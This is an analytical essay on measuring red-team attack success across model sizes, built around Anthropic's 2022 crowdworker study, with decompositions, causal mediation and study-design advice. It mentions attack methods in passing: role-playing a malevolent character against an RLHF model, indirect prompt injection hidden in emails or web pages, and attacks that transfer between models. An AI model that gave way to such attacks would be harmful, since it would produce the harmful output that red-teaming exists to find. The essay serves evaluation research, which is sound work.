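# How red-teamers' adaptation affects comparisons of attack success across model sizes

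## Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study and the size trend it reported

Red teaming a language model means deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output, so that its developers can measure the weakness or fix it. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks (or of attack goals) that a judge counts as successful. Suppose red-teamers try two models built by the same method, one about twenty times as large as the other, and succeed in 40 of 100 conversations with the small model and 20 of 100 with the large one. The larger model may be harder to attack, but the same percentages could also arise because weaker red-teamers happened to get it, or because the people who got it ran into refusals early, decided that nothing would work, and turned to milder requests or stopped trying.

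Human red-teamers adapt to the model they are attacking. A fixed list of attacks is the same for every model, but a red-teamer reads each reply before choosing the next move. Adaptation here means any change in tactics, effort or persistence caused by a model's responses. It is a large part of what makes human red-teamers useful, but it also means their attack success rate depends on how they respond to the model as well as on the model itself. Anyone comparing model sizes therefore has to work out how much of a difference in success rate is due to the model.

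Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, trace red teaming from military war-gaming, where a red team thought like the enemy to find holes in a plan, to cybersecurity, where red teams simulate break-ins. For language models, the attack success rate has become the standard measure. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 66 reported one.

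Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran an unusually well-documented public study of how model size affects attack success. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers, people who take on short tasks online, to attack dialogue models of three sizes. The workers made 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. The main result was a size trend, meaning a change in measured attack success as models grow. Models that had gone through a particular kind of safety training became harder to attack with size, and the other models did not.

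### Three sizes and four model types

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The study used models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (2.7B, 13B and 52B). These counts exclude the embedding parameters, which turn tokens (words or pieces of words) into the vectors that the network works on. The models belong to a series of seven that Askell, Bai and colleagues built and described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Each model in the series is roughly four times as large as the one before. They kept the network's proportions fixed and trained every model on 400 billion tokens from the same mix of web pages, books and code, so the models differ in little besides size, as a size comparison requires.

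After this training, a model only continues text. Ganguli and colleagues made four types of dialogue assistant at each size, for twelve models in all.

The plain model is the control and has no safety measure. Its prompt has one short sample conversation before the user's first message, enough to make it answer in dialogue form.

The prompted model is given fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Askell and colleagues wrote this prompt, which is about 4,600 words long. In none of the conversations does the assistant refuse to help with something harmful. They also introduced a method called context distillation, which removes the need for the prompt at run time by training a copy of the model to make the same predictions without the prompt as the original makes with it. In the public data, the prompted models are labeled "distilled".

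The other two types depend on a preference model, a separate model that learns from human choices between responses. In this study the choices came from red-teamers, who saw two responses at a time and marked the more harmful one. From many such pairs the preference model learned to give the less harmful response a higher score. Only differences between scores carry meaning. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the companion paper on how Anthropic trained these models, used the standard conversion into a probability:

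P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When the preference model gives two responses equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one. They should prefer a response that scores one point higher about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88% of the time. A model can get a good harmlessness score by refusing everything, so the researchers also trained the preference model on comparisons in which workers had picked the more helpful response.

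Rejection sampling uses the preference model to filter responses and leaves the underlying model unchanged. At every turn, the prompted model generates sixteen responses, the preference model ranks them by harmfulness, and the red-teamer sees only the two least harmful.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the prompted model and adjusts its parameters so that the preference model scores its responses highly. This takes a lot of computing during training and little afterwards, while the reverse is true of rejection sampling. The protection RLHF gives a model comes from the harmlessness data behind the reward, rather than from the method itself. Bai and colleagues found that models they had trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone were far easier to red-team than those they had trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

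Ganguli and colleagues trained each RLHF model with a preference model of the same size, so the 2.7B model learned from a 2.7B preference model and the 52B model from a 52B one. Larger preference models also predict human choices more accurately; Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of size. The RLHF size trend in Ganguli and colleagues' study therefore combines the effects of a larger dialogue model and a better preference model. The study did not include a small model trained with a large preference model, which would have helped separate the two effects.

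### What the red-teamers did

The 324 workers were all in the United States. 307 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and were paid by the task, and 17 came from Upwork and were paid by the hour. Ganguli and colleagues asked them to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and gave them a short list of example topics but otherwise let them choose. Before each attack, workers wrote a brief description of their plan. They were asked to be creative, keep each attack to a single topic and avoid obvious profanity. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on each worker's own sense of it.

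After each message, the worker saw two responses, picked the more harmful one, and continued the conversation from there. Workers were asked to take four turns, but the interface did not enforce this, and most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). Each paid task consisted of five conversations, usually on five different topics, and workers could do as many tasks as they liked.

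Workers saw two responses at each turn, and each choice between them added a labelled pair to the preference model's training data. Showing two responses also made the attacks stronger. If a model gives a harmful response to some message with probability p, and the two responses are independent draws, the worker sees at least one harmful response with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which is 19% when p = 10%. An attack success rate from this study therefore reflects two draws per turn over a conversation of no fixed length, and it will look high compared with a rate from a test that takes one response to one message.

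The software assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had. Random assignment is the design's best feature for comparing model sizes, because it stops workers from choosing easy targets and tends to spread skilled and unskilled workers evenly across models. It has two limits.

Red-teamers can only have been assigned models that existed at the time. The rejection-sampling and RLHF models required a preference model, which in turn required a large number of attacks on the prompted model. Bai and colleagues report that the 52B prompted model was the only one available at the start of the project, and that their pool of crowdworkers changed over time and probably improved. A comparison between the prompted and RLHF models is therefore partly a comparison between earlier and later months. For the size trend, it matters more whether all three sizes of RLHF model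 were available in the same weeks. This cannot be determined from the public data, which don't include the dates of attacks.

The other limit is that blinding hides only the model's identity. A worker who did not know whether the assistant was a 2.7B plain model or a 52B RLHF model could still see how it answered and change approach after the first reply. Randomization makes the groups of attackers similar at the start, but their behaviour can diverge as they adapt to the models' different responses.

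### How many attacks each model received

The twelve models received very unequal shares of the work. These are the counts that Ganguli and colleagues give, with totals added:

| Size | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 | 7,138 |
| 13B | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 | 8,316 |
| 52B | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 | 23,507 |
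| Total | 5,152 | 21,957 | 3,981 | 7,871 | 38,961 |

The 52B prompted model received 17,739 attacks, about 46% of the total. The study was both an experiment and a data-collection effort, and the need for training data determined how many attacks this model received. The preference models were trained on comparisons that workers made while attacking this one model.

Averaging attack success by size across all model types in this dataset would make large models look more vulnerable than they were, because the mix of types changes with size. The prompted type's share of attacks rose from 29% at 2.7B to three quarters at 52B, while the RLHF share fell from 35% to 13%. Prompted models were easier to attack than rejection-sampling models of the same size, and at 52B they were also easier to attack than the RLHF model. Size comparisons therefore have to be made within one model type, as Ganguli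 and colleagues made theirs.

The samples within each model type are reasonably large. The RLHF trend is based on 7,871 attacks, a fifth of the total, with more than 2,000 at each model size. If a third of attacks succeeded and the attacks were independent, the standard error for a size with 2,292 attacks would be about one percentage point. However, the attacks were not independent, because about 50 workers produced some 80% of them, so the real uncertainty is larger than the sample sizes suggest.

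### The results on each measure

Ganguli and colleagues measured success in two ways, and the two disagree about size.

Workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with more at 0 than at 4, and the researchers put the share of attacks that workers reported as successful at roughly 35%. That share depends on which ratings count as success. In *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) reanalysed the data and counted only a rating of 4 as success. Their counts add up to 8,934 successful attacks, or 23%.

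Workers' average ratings of their own success differed by model type but showed no clear trend with size in any of the four types, including RLHF. Workers reported the least success against the rejection-sampling models. They reported about equal success against the plain and prompted models, which surprised the researchers because the fourteen-conversation prompt had been effective in their earlier tests with fixed prompts.

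The preference model gives each of the assistant's responses a harmlessness score, taking into account the conversation so far, and the researchers used the lowest score as the result for the whole attack. If the assistant's three responses score 1.2, 0.3 and −1.5, the attack gets −1.5. Higher scores mean less harm, so a rising average means that the worst responses red-teamers elicit are becoming less harmful.

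Only the RLHF models showed a size trend. Their average score rose from 2.7B to 13B to 52B, while the scores of the plain, prompted and rejection-sampling models stayed roughly flat. The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack across the range, but at 52B the RLHF model was equally resistant. The trend can therefore also be read as larger RLHF models catching up to the resistance that filtering sixteen responses had already given the smallest model. Ganguli and colleagues add that the rejection-sampling models tended to be harmless by being evasive. Despite their higher averages, both the RLHF and rejection-sampling models still produced many responses with very low scores.

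The claim that RLHF models become harder to red-team as they grow therefore rests on the harmlessness score alone. The paper's abstract includes the claim without naming a measure or indicating that the red-teamers reported no such trend. The policy memo that Anthropic issued a month later under the same title, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, also leaves out what the red-teamers reported. Its only chart of results by size shows average harmlessness scores, and the text beneath the chart repeats the claim.

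There are reasons to distrust both measures. Independent reviewers agreed only poorly to fairly on which attacks had succeeded, so any rating is noisy, and that noise could hide a real trend in the self-ratings. The harmlessness score comes from a preference model, the kind of model whose scores RLHF training aims to maximize, so some of any rise in the score is an expected result of the training. Because only one measure showed a trend, the study supports a weaker claim than its headline: larger RLHF models gave responses that the preference model scored as less harmful, and red-teamers did not report less success with them.

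### The model's part and the red-teamers' part

Even if the score is a fair measure of harm, the red-teamers' behavior could have contributed to the trend. Each conversation is scored by its lowest-scoring turn, so a longer conversation gives the model more chances to record a bad result. Suppose two models are equally likely to produce a harmful response at any given turn. If red-teamers abandon one after a single refusal and press the other for four turns, the abandoned model will end up with the better average score. Ganguli and colleagues report that using the mean score over a conversation instead of the minimum made no significant difference to their results, which counts against the idea that taking the minimum produced the trend. However, red-teamers may also have given up before trying their most effective requests, and neither the mean nor the minimum would reflect requests they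 never sent.

The same pool of workers attacked all twelve models, and for three of the four model types their results hardly changed with size on either measure. This makes a general explanation, such as large models being more intimidating or more tiring to talk to, unlikely. Refusals could still explain the trend. If larger RLHF models refused more often or more firmly, and workers responded by softening their requests, attack success would fall with size only in RLHF models, which matches the scores.

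To check for differences between workers, the researchers fitted a statistical model that controlled for each worker's average ability, the harmfulness of the plan the worker had written beforehand, and the platform. They report that the main results held. These adjustments account for who attacked and what they set out to do, but no variable in the analysis records how a worker responded to repeated refusals.

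The results depended on which attacks the crowdworkers thought to try. Anthropic staff who red-teamed the models informally found successful kinds of attack that do not appear in the 38,961 transcripts. One of them, which worked on the RLHF model, was to ask it to play a malevolent character. The researchers also noticed that no crowdworker asked for harmful code, although the models' training data included code. Some workers reused a template with small changes because they earned more by finishing more tasks. The RLHF scores therefore measure how well the models resisted the attacks that this crowd made, for this pay, in conversations of a few turns. Crowdworkers who knew about role-play attacks might have found a different trend with model size, or no trend.

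### Why the study is still useful

The twelve models date from 2021 and 2022, so the study's results don't show how safe current models are. Its transcripts have also become dated as a test. The HELM Safety leaderboard, run by Stanford researchers, now sends prompts from them to newer models as a fixed attack set. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, an entry in a Stanford collection of test results, lists the set as having 995 items, results for 81 models and a status of "saturated", which generally means that scores bunch too near the top to tell models apart.

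The study has held up better as evidence about method. Harandizadeh and colleagues called its data one of the few openly accessible red-team datasets, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues count it among four widely used ones. The latter note that researchers rarely document the choices behind a dataset. Ganguli and colleagues documented theirs, including the task wording, the pay and the points where they were unsure how to proceed. The study also remains large for a manual exercise. An earlier public dataset of the same kind had about 5,000 conversations, with models no larger than 2.7B parameters, and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) still places the study in the group of exercises with 100 to 999 red-teamers. Such datasets are scarce partly because they are expensive. Ganguli and colleagues estimated the crowdworkers' pay alone at $60,000 or more, and the total,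 including engineering and computing, at ten or more times that.

For each attack, the public file gives the transcript, the model's size and type, the self-rating, the lowest harmlessness score, the worker's written plan and its score, the platform, and an anonymous number for the worker. With these, an outsider can follow one person from model to model, count turns, and read what people did after a refusal. Checking the headline result is harder because Anthropic did not release the preference model, so nobody outside the company can use it to rescore the transcripts or score new ones. Harandizadeh and colleagues, who wanted harmlessness scores for other prompts, had to train a substitute to imitate the published scores.

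## Deciding what the comparison should hold constant

Outsiders can count refusals and changes of tactic in the public file from Anthropic's study, but how they should use those counts depends on the question they are asking. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists four things besides the model that determine a success rate: the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the assumptions about who is attacking, and the sampling. Red-teamers who adapt change the procedure as they go, so anyone comparing model sizes has to decide whether to hold the red-teamers' behavior fixed or let it vary.

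### Splitting the difference in success

Let p_m(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds on model m, and let D_m(a) be that attack's share of everything people send to model m. The observed success rate R_m is the average of p_m over the mix D_m:

R_m = Σ D_m(a) × p_m(a)

The difference between a large and a small model then splits into two sums:

R_large − R_small = Σ D_small(a) × [p_large(a) − p_small(a)] + Σ [D_large(a) − D_small(a)] × p_large(a)

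The first sum is how much success would change if people sent the large model the same mix of attacks they send the small one. The second is how much success changes because they send the large model a different mix.

An invented example shows how much the mix of attacks can matter. Suppose red-teamers make only direct and indirect requests. Direct requests succeed 40% of the time on the small model and 10% on the large one, while indirect requests succeed 50% and 40% of the time. Red-teamers send the small model 80% direct requests and 20% indirect ones, so 42% of their attacks on it succeed. The table gives three ways they might attack the large model.

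| Behavior on the large model (invented) | Direct share | Success on large model | Total change from 42% | Change with mix held fixed | Change due to new mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as before | 80% | 16% | −26 points | −26 | 0 |
| Switch to indirect requests | 20% | 34% | −8 points | −26 | +18 |
| Give up early | 95% | 11.5% | −30.5 points | −26 | −4.5 |

People who give up early send mostly direct requests because they stop before trying anything else. Every row compares the same two models, yet the measured drop in attack success ranges from 8 to 30.5 points. Adaptation can therefore hide a size trend or exaggerate it. If everyone had switched to indirect requests, the attack success rate on the large model would have been 40% and the trend would have almost disappeared, even though the large model resists both kinds of attack better.

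Economists use the same split to study wage gaps. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) calls it the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. A second version holds the large model's mix fixed instead of the small one's. In the switching case, that mix would have succeeded 48% of the time on the small model. The difference between the models then accounts for a 14-point drop and the switch for a 6-point gain, which again adds up to −8. The switch adds less in this version because indirect requests have a 10-point advantage on the small model, compared with 30 points on the large one.

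The two versions can even give an effect opposite signs. If direct requests had succeeded 60% of the time on the small model, the switch would count as a gain of 18 points in one version and a loss of 6 in the other. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar et al., 2026) reports such reversals in hospital data. Among intensive-care patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher than women's. Differences in the patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to this gap when women were the reference group and took 0.7 points off it when men were, although the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both versions and warn against averaging them, because an average hides the disagreement when the signs differ.

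Applying the split to real transcripts takes some care. If people stop sending direct requests to the large model, there is little evidence of how well those requests would have worked, and someone may have to try the small model's attacks on the large model to find out. The categories also have to be narrow enough. If people send milder direct requests to the large model, an analyst who groups all direct requests together will mistake the change in requests for a difference between the models.

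### Adaptation is a mediator, and unequal skill is a confounder

When red-teamers send more indirect requests to the large model, an analyst might adjust for tactics to make the comparison fair. This adjustment can be a mistake, depending on why the tactics differ.

If the larger model refuses more often and people respond by switching, the switch is a mediator because size causes it and it accounts for part of size's effect on success. A confounder also affects success and differs between sizes, but for reasons other than size. Skill is a confounder if stronger red-teamers happened to get the small model. Collection date is another if the large model's attacks came from later months, when the crowd had more practice. Any comparison of sizes should remove confounders. Randomly assigning people to models during the same weeks does this on average, but it doesn't remove mediators, which arise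 after the assignment.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses a medical example that carries over well. A drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Here size plays the part of the drug, refusals are the headaches, and a change of tactics is the aspirin. Pearl distinguishes three effects:

- The total effect lets patients take aspirin as they please. For red teaming, people adapt freely, and the invented example gives a drop of 8 or 30.5 points depending on what they do.
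- The controlled direct effect fixes one dose of aspirin for everybody. If every red-teamer must use direct requests, success drops by 30 points, and if everyone must use indirect ones it drops by 10.
- The natural direct effect keeps each patient on the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Each red-teamer sends the large model what they would have sent to the small one, and success drops by 26 points.

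The natural direct effect matches the first sum in the split above if success depends on the attack and not on who sends it. Pearl notes that measuring this effect for a drug means testing the same patients with and without the drug, which is seldom feasible. This is easier with language models because testers can send a message written for one model to another. However, follow-up messages may make no sense after a different reply.

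Adjusting for a mediator gives the wrong answer when the aim is to estimate the total effect. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null* that the error can go in any direction. They simulated the effect of education on breast cancer, with smoking as a mediator. Education reduced smoking, and smoking raised the risk of cancer. In total, higher education increased the risk by 2 percentage points, but adjusting for smoking raised the estimate to 13 points. Adjustment usually exaggerates or reverses an effect when the part that runs through the mediator opposes the rest, and shrinks it when both parts have the same direction.

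In the invented example, adjusting for tactics means comparing direct requests with direct requests and indirect with indirect, so the adjusted drop must lie between 10 and 30 points. That overstates the total drop if people switched tactics (8 points) and understates it if they gave up (30.5 points).

It is not always obvious whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for the harmfulness of each worker's written plan as a possible confounder. Workers wrote each plan before the conversation began, so the only model replies that could have influenced it were those in earlier conversations. If the same model answered several of the five conversations in a task, a worker who had met refusals might have planned something milder the next time, which would make the plan partly a mediator. The adjustment left the main results intact, so the choice to adjust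 probably made little difference in that study.

Effort can also be a mediator. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI had 127 people attack GPT-5-Mini and a version trained further to follow higher-priority instructions when a user's message conflicts with them. The red-teamers averaged 33 attempts per task on the original and 52 on the retrained version. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original and 11.7% with the retrained version. Per attempt, the success rates were 1.5% and 0.4%. Some of the difference in attempts may be because people stopped once they succeeded, and they succeeded more often on the original.

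People worked harder on the more resistant model in this study, though it did not compare model sizes. The payment scheme encouraged this extra effort, since those who succeeded at a task shared a bounty, usually of $510. Anthropic's per-task pay in 2022 discouraged persistence for most workers, because spending longer on a task did not raise their earnings.

### Four questions about model size

There are at least four reasonable choices of what to hold constant, and each answers a different question.

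| Held constant | Free to vary | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The attacks | The models' responses | Does the larger model resist this list better? |
| The pool of people, their instructions and their pay | Tactics, effort and persistence | How often would people like these succeed against each model? |
| The people and the attack budget: tries, turns or hours per goal | Tactics | How often do people succeed for the same effort? |
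| The thoroughness of the search for attacks | Which attack turns out to work best | How badly does each model fail against the best attack found? |

Sending every model **the same attacks** is suitable for testing claims about methods that already circulate, which users can copy without understanding them, and for checking whether a new model still has an old weakness. It provides little evidence about people who change their attacks after a refusal. For instance, the fourteen-conversation prompt had looked effective in Anthropic's fixed-prompt tests but not in red teaming. Ganguli and colleagues suggest this may be because the fixed prompts were less adversarial than live conversations.

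A fixed list may also differ from the messages a released model receives. Kaur compared two widely used lists of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found the list entries more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how much the lists differ from real attacks. In general, a model's success on one set of messages puts no limit on its failure rate on another unless there is reason to think the sets are alike.

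Letting **the same people adapt freely** suits a claim about what will happen after release, because real users also rephrase, persist and give up. But the red-teamers need to resemble those users in skill and motivation. A crowdworker paid by the task may stop much sooner than someone who wants the harmful output. Anthropic's size comparison let red-teamers adapt in this way, so its headline result reflects both the RLHF models and this crowd's reactions to them.

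Free adaptation also changes what counts as one observation. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. An independent repetition needs a different person who starts again with no information from the first trial. Counting each message as a separate trial makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Giving people **the same attack budget** suits a claim about how much work an attacker must do to get a given result. The unit matters, since twenty quick tries take much less time than twenty carefully planned ones. If people can stop early, a maximum number of tries doesn't equalize effort unless there is also a minimum. In OpenAI's experiment, equal numbers of attempts would probably have widened the gap between the two versions, because people had made more attempts against the version with the lower success rate.

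Comparing models by **the best attack found** against each suits claims about rare and severe harms, where one working method could spread quickly. A model that resists nearly every attack is still unsafe in this sense if a single copyable attack defeats it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes people as often the most effective attackers and reports a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes to find attacks on defended systems. More searching tends to find a better attack, which makes it difficult to compare model sizes this way. For example, comparing the worst responses from Anthropic's 52B and 2.7B prompted models would penalize the larger one because it received almost nine times as many attacks.

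Very strong attackers can also be poor at telling models apart. In Kaur's made-up example, if a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, five failures in a row cut the odds by a factor of less than eight. Likewise, a red team that succeeds against every model size nearly every time will reveal little about how attack success changes with size.

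### Two conditions for comparing success rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how to state the chosen question precisely. It treats an observed success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, the estimand. To define it, researchers specify a threat model with three parts: exact criteria for success, a distribution of attack goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and access. They must also state how individual attempts combine into success on a goal.

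Two success rates are comparable if the quantities being estimated make sense to compare for the claim at hand (conceptual coherence) and the observed rates are sound estimates of those quantities (measurement validity). Chouldechova and colleagues explain coherence with a medical trial. No one would call a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. They found the equivalent mistake in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for an attack method that had 392 attempts at each goal and 31% for a method that had one.

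A coherent size trend uses the same success criteria, goals and conditions at every size. A red-teamer who meets a refusal may ask for the same thing indirectly, which changes only the tactic, or settle for something milder, which changes the goal. Success rates at different sizes then cover different goals. The workers in Anthropic's 2022 study picked their own goals, so this could have happened there. A researcher who wants to know how size affects success on the same goals should assign the goals and let the red-teamers choose their tactics.

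A comparison can be valid even when the goals differ. Chouldechova and colleagues accept comparisons between categories of harm, even if one category's prompts are easier than another's, as long as the prompts in each category reflect what users send, because the rates then describe behavior in real use. The same reasoning applies to size. If users of a large model ask for different things than users of a small one, comparing the two rates shows how often each model misbehaves in practice, but it does not isolate the effect of size.

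The messages don't have to be identical either. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that repeating a procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French, though both should use the same definition of toxic speech. An identical test is also unfair if the newer model's developers trained it on the questions. Adaptive red teaming can therefore meet the coherence condition, and using a fixed attack set doesn't guarantee valid measurements.

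Whether attack success is a valid measure of safety depends partly on whether the goals are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that another research team had used as examples of violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. Complying with one would clearly have broken the rules, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. If a larger model gave fuller answers to acceptable prompts like those two, a researcher could mistake its greater ability for weaker safety.

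Validity also depends on the judge, because its error rates can differ between models and create a false trend. Checking for these errors requires a definition of success, but Wan and colleagues found that researchers often take theirs from an earlier dataset, classifier or judge prompt without stating it. Anthropic's study had no set definition of "harmful". This may partly explain why its two measures gave different results on the effect of model size, since a self-rating reflects one worker's view and a harmlessness score reflects a pattern learned from many workers' views.

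Some red teaming doesn't require these decisions. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude work that serves as an "existence proof", which aims to find examples of bad behavior or kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. The role-play weakness that Anthropic's staff found in the RLHF model was worth fixing, however often attacks that used it succeeded. The staff would have needed a success rate, and a threat model to define it, only if they wanted to claim that the weakness grew or shrank with model size.

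## Separating red-teamers' skill from model size

If better red-teamers happen to attack the large model, it will look easier to attack than it is. Researchers can correct some of this bias afterwards with statistical adjustment, but they have more control before the first attack, when they decide who attacks which model, in what order and in which weeks.

### Assigning people to models

The simplest method is to give each person one model size at random. Skilled people are then equally likely to get any size, as are people with unmeasured traits such as patience or familiarity with published attacks. But randomization balances the groups only on average, and red teams are often small. Suppose people's success rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and 17 people attack each size. Average success rates against two equally resistant models would then differ by at least 5 points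 about a third of the time because of differences in skill alone.

If each person attacks every size, differences in skill largely cancel out, because researchers compare each person's results across models. Medical researchers call this a crossover design. Its weakness is that earlier attacks affect later ones. People improve with practice, so if everyone starts with the small model, they will be more experienced when they attack the large one. Randomizing the order spreads the practice evenly across sizes. With three sizes, there are six possible orders, and researchers can assign the same number of people to each.

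Randomizing the order in which people attack the models doesn't fully solve the problem if practice on one model helps more against a second than practice on the second helps against the first. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found a strong asymmetry of this kind. They ran a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models by hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. They then tried successful attacks from each model on the others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, while none that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. In a crossover study, people who start with the more resistant model may therefore bring strong attacks to the weaker one, while people who start with the weaker model gain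 little. This makes the weaker model look worse and exaggerates the gap, even when results are averaged over both orders. Researchers can check for this effect by looking only at the first model each person attacked.

OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* experiment, which compared versions of GPT-5-Mini, limited this carryover in another way. Guo and colleagues assigned each of their 127 red-teamers ten combinations of a system and a type of task, and never gave anyone the same type of task twice, so nobody could reuse a solution from one system for the same task on another. Everyone who succeeded at a combination split its bounty, which gave red-teamers a reason not to share their methods. The researchers wanted to discourage sharing because it would have made individuals look more skilled than they were. The results cover nearly equal numbers of tasks on the three systems (271, 265 and 268).

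Hiding which model is which helps keep red-teamers' expectations from affecting their effort. People who know they have the largest model might try harder, or might assume it will refuse and put in less effort. If red-teamers talk to one another, each person should see different labels for the models, or word will spread that "model B" is the easy one. Red-teamers may still recognize a model from its replies.

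Collecting attacks on all model sizes in the same weeks helps keep changes over time from being mistaken for effects of size. During a study, the crowd gains practice, workers leave and join, new kinds of attack circulate, and researchers may revise the task. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reports an experiment that kept the same AI attacker and changed only its instructions, across 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions with examples of harm were associated with higher attack success, and those with explicit definitions of harm with lower success. The attacker was an AI model, so the effects on people may differ. But if a team added examples to its instructions partway through a study and then moved on to the large model, it could mistake the examples' effect for an effect of size.

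### How the 2022 study assigned its workers

Ganguli and colleagues assigned models at random and hid their identities from workers, which gives the study two of these four protections. Their paper does not say whether the software picked a new model for each conversation, for each task of five conversations, or once per worker. This matters because about 50 of the 324 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. If workers kept the same model throughout, each of the twelve models had only about four of these prolific workers, and one unusually good attacker could have changed a model's average. A new draw for each conversation would have spread every prolific worker's attacks across all the models available at the time. The worker IDs in the public data would show how each person's attacks were distributed across models.

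The workers also differed in ability. The researchers estimated each worker's effectiveness, with a confidence interval, from the harmlessness scores of the responses that worker obtained, and found some workers "particularly effective".

The effect of the study's timing is harder to assess. The rejection-sampling and RLHF models were introduced later than the 52B prompted model, so comparisons between the types also reflect whatever else changed in the meantime. In the datasheet, an appendix on data collection, the researchers mention "continuous iterations to the task interface" to protect workers from harm, so the task itself may have changed as well.

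The delay could distort the RLHF size trend only if workers attacked the three RLHF sizes at different times. Neither the paper nor the public data gives the dates or order of the attacks, but the worker numbers allow a partial check. If mostly different workers attacked each size, one likely explanation would be that the attacks were collected in different periods. If the workers were mostly the same, different periods would be less likely but still possible, since the same people could have attacked one size in March and another in May.

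### The adjustment for skill

Ganguli and colleagues tried to rule out differences between workers with a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates an average effect for the whole group together with a separate adjustment for each person. In symbols, for attack i by worker j:

y_ij = μ + u_j + a × intent_ij + b × MTurk_j + S_size + T_type + I_size,type + e_ij

Here y is the measure of success. They fitted the model once to the self-ratings and once to the lowest harmlessness score in each conversation. The other terms are:

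- μ is the overall baseline.
- u_j is worker j's intercept, which raises or lowers all of that worker's results by the same amount.
- intent is the harmlessness score of the plan the worker wrote before the conversation, and a is its effect.
- MTurk is 1 for workers from Mechanical Turk and 0 for those from Upwork, and b is the difference between the platforms.
- S, T and I are the effects of size, model type and their interaction. The interaction lets the size trend differ between types, which is essential because only the RLHF models showed one.
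- e_ij is whatever remains unexplained.

The adjusted difference between the 52B and 2.7B RLHF models is then the difference between their S terms plus the difference between their I terms. The best evidence for it comes from people who attacked both sizes. If a worker gets unusually harmful responses from every model, u_j accounts for this, so the worker's attacks don't count against any one model. A mixed model pulls the estimate of u_j toward the group average for people with only a few attacks, so it gives little information about the skill of most of the 324 workers. With self-ratings as the outcome, u_j also reflects how generously each worker rates, as well as skill, because some people would rate the same conversation higher than others.

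The researchers examined the coefficients for size, type and their interaction and concluded that their main results held. They did not publish the coefficients, their standard errors or the amount of variation between workers, so readers can't tell whether the adjustment left the RLHF trend unchanged or reduced it by a third. The public file has all the variables in the equation, so outsiders can refit the model.

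Ganguli and colleagues also ran a version of the analysis that used one measure of success to help predict the other, and again found no change in the main results. This result is weak evidence about confounding because both measures describe the outcome of the same conversation. For example, the version that predicts harmlessness scores compares those scores across model sizes among attacks that workers had rated as equally successful. It doesn't test whether better workers happened to attack certain sizes.

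The adjustment for intent is also rough. The preference model was trained on an assistant's responses, and the researchers note that a worker's description of a plan is unlike that data. If the model's score measures a plan's ambition poorly, adjusting for it removes only part of the difference between ambitious and mild plans.

The equation also gives each worker one skill level for all twelve models. It has no random slopes, which would let the effect of size vary between workers. Adding them means replacing u_j with u_j + v_j × size, where v_j is the difference between the effect of size on worker j's results and the average effect. Without v_j, the analysis can't show whether skill matters more on larger models. It may also make the average trend look too certain, because if size affects workers very differently, the trend depends heavily on which 50 or so people did most of the red-teaming.

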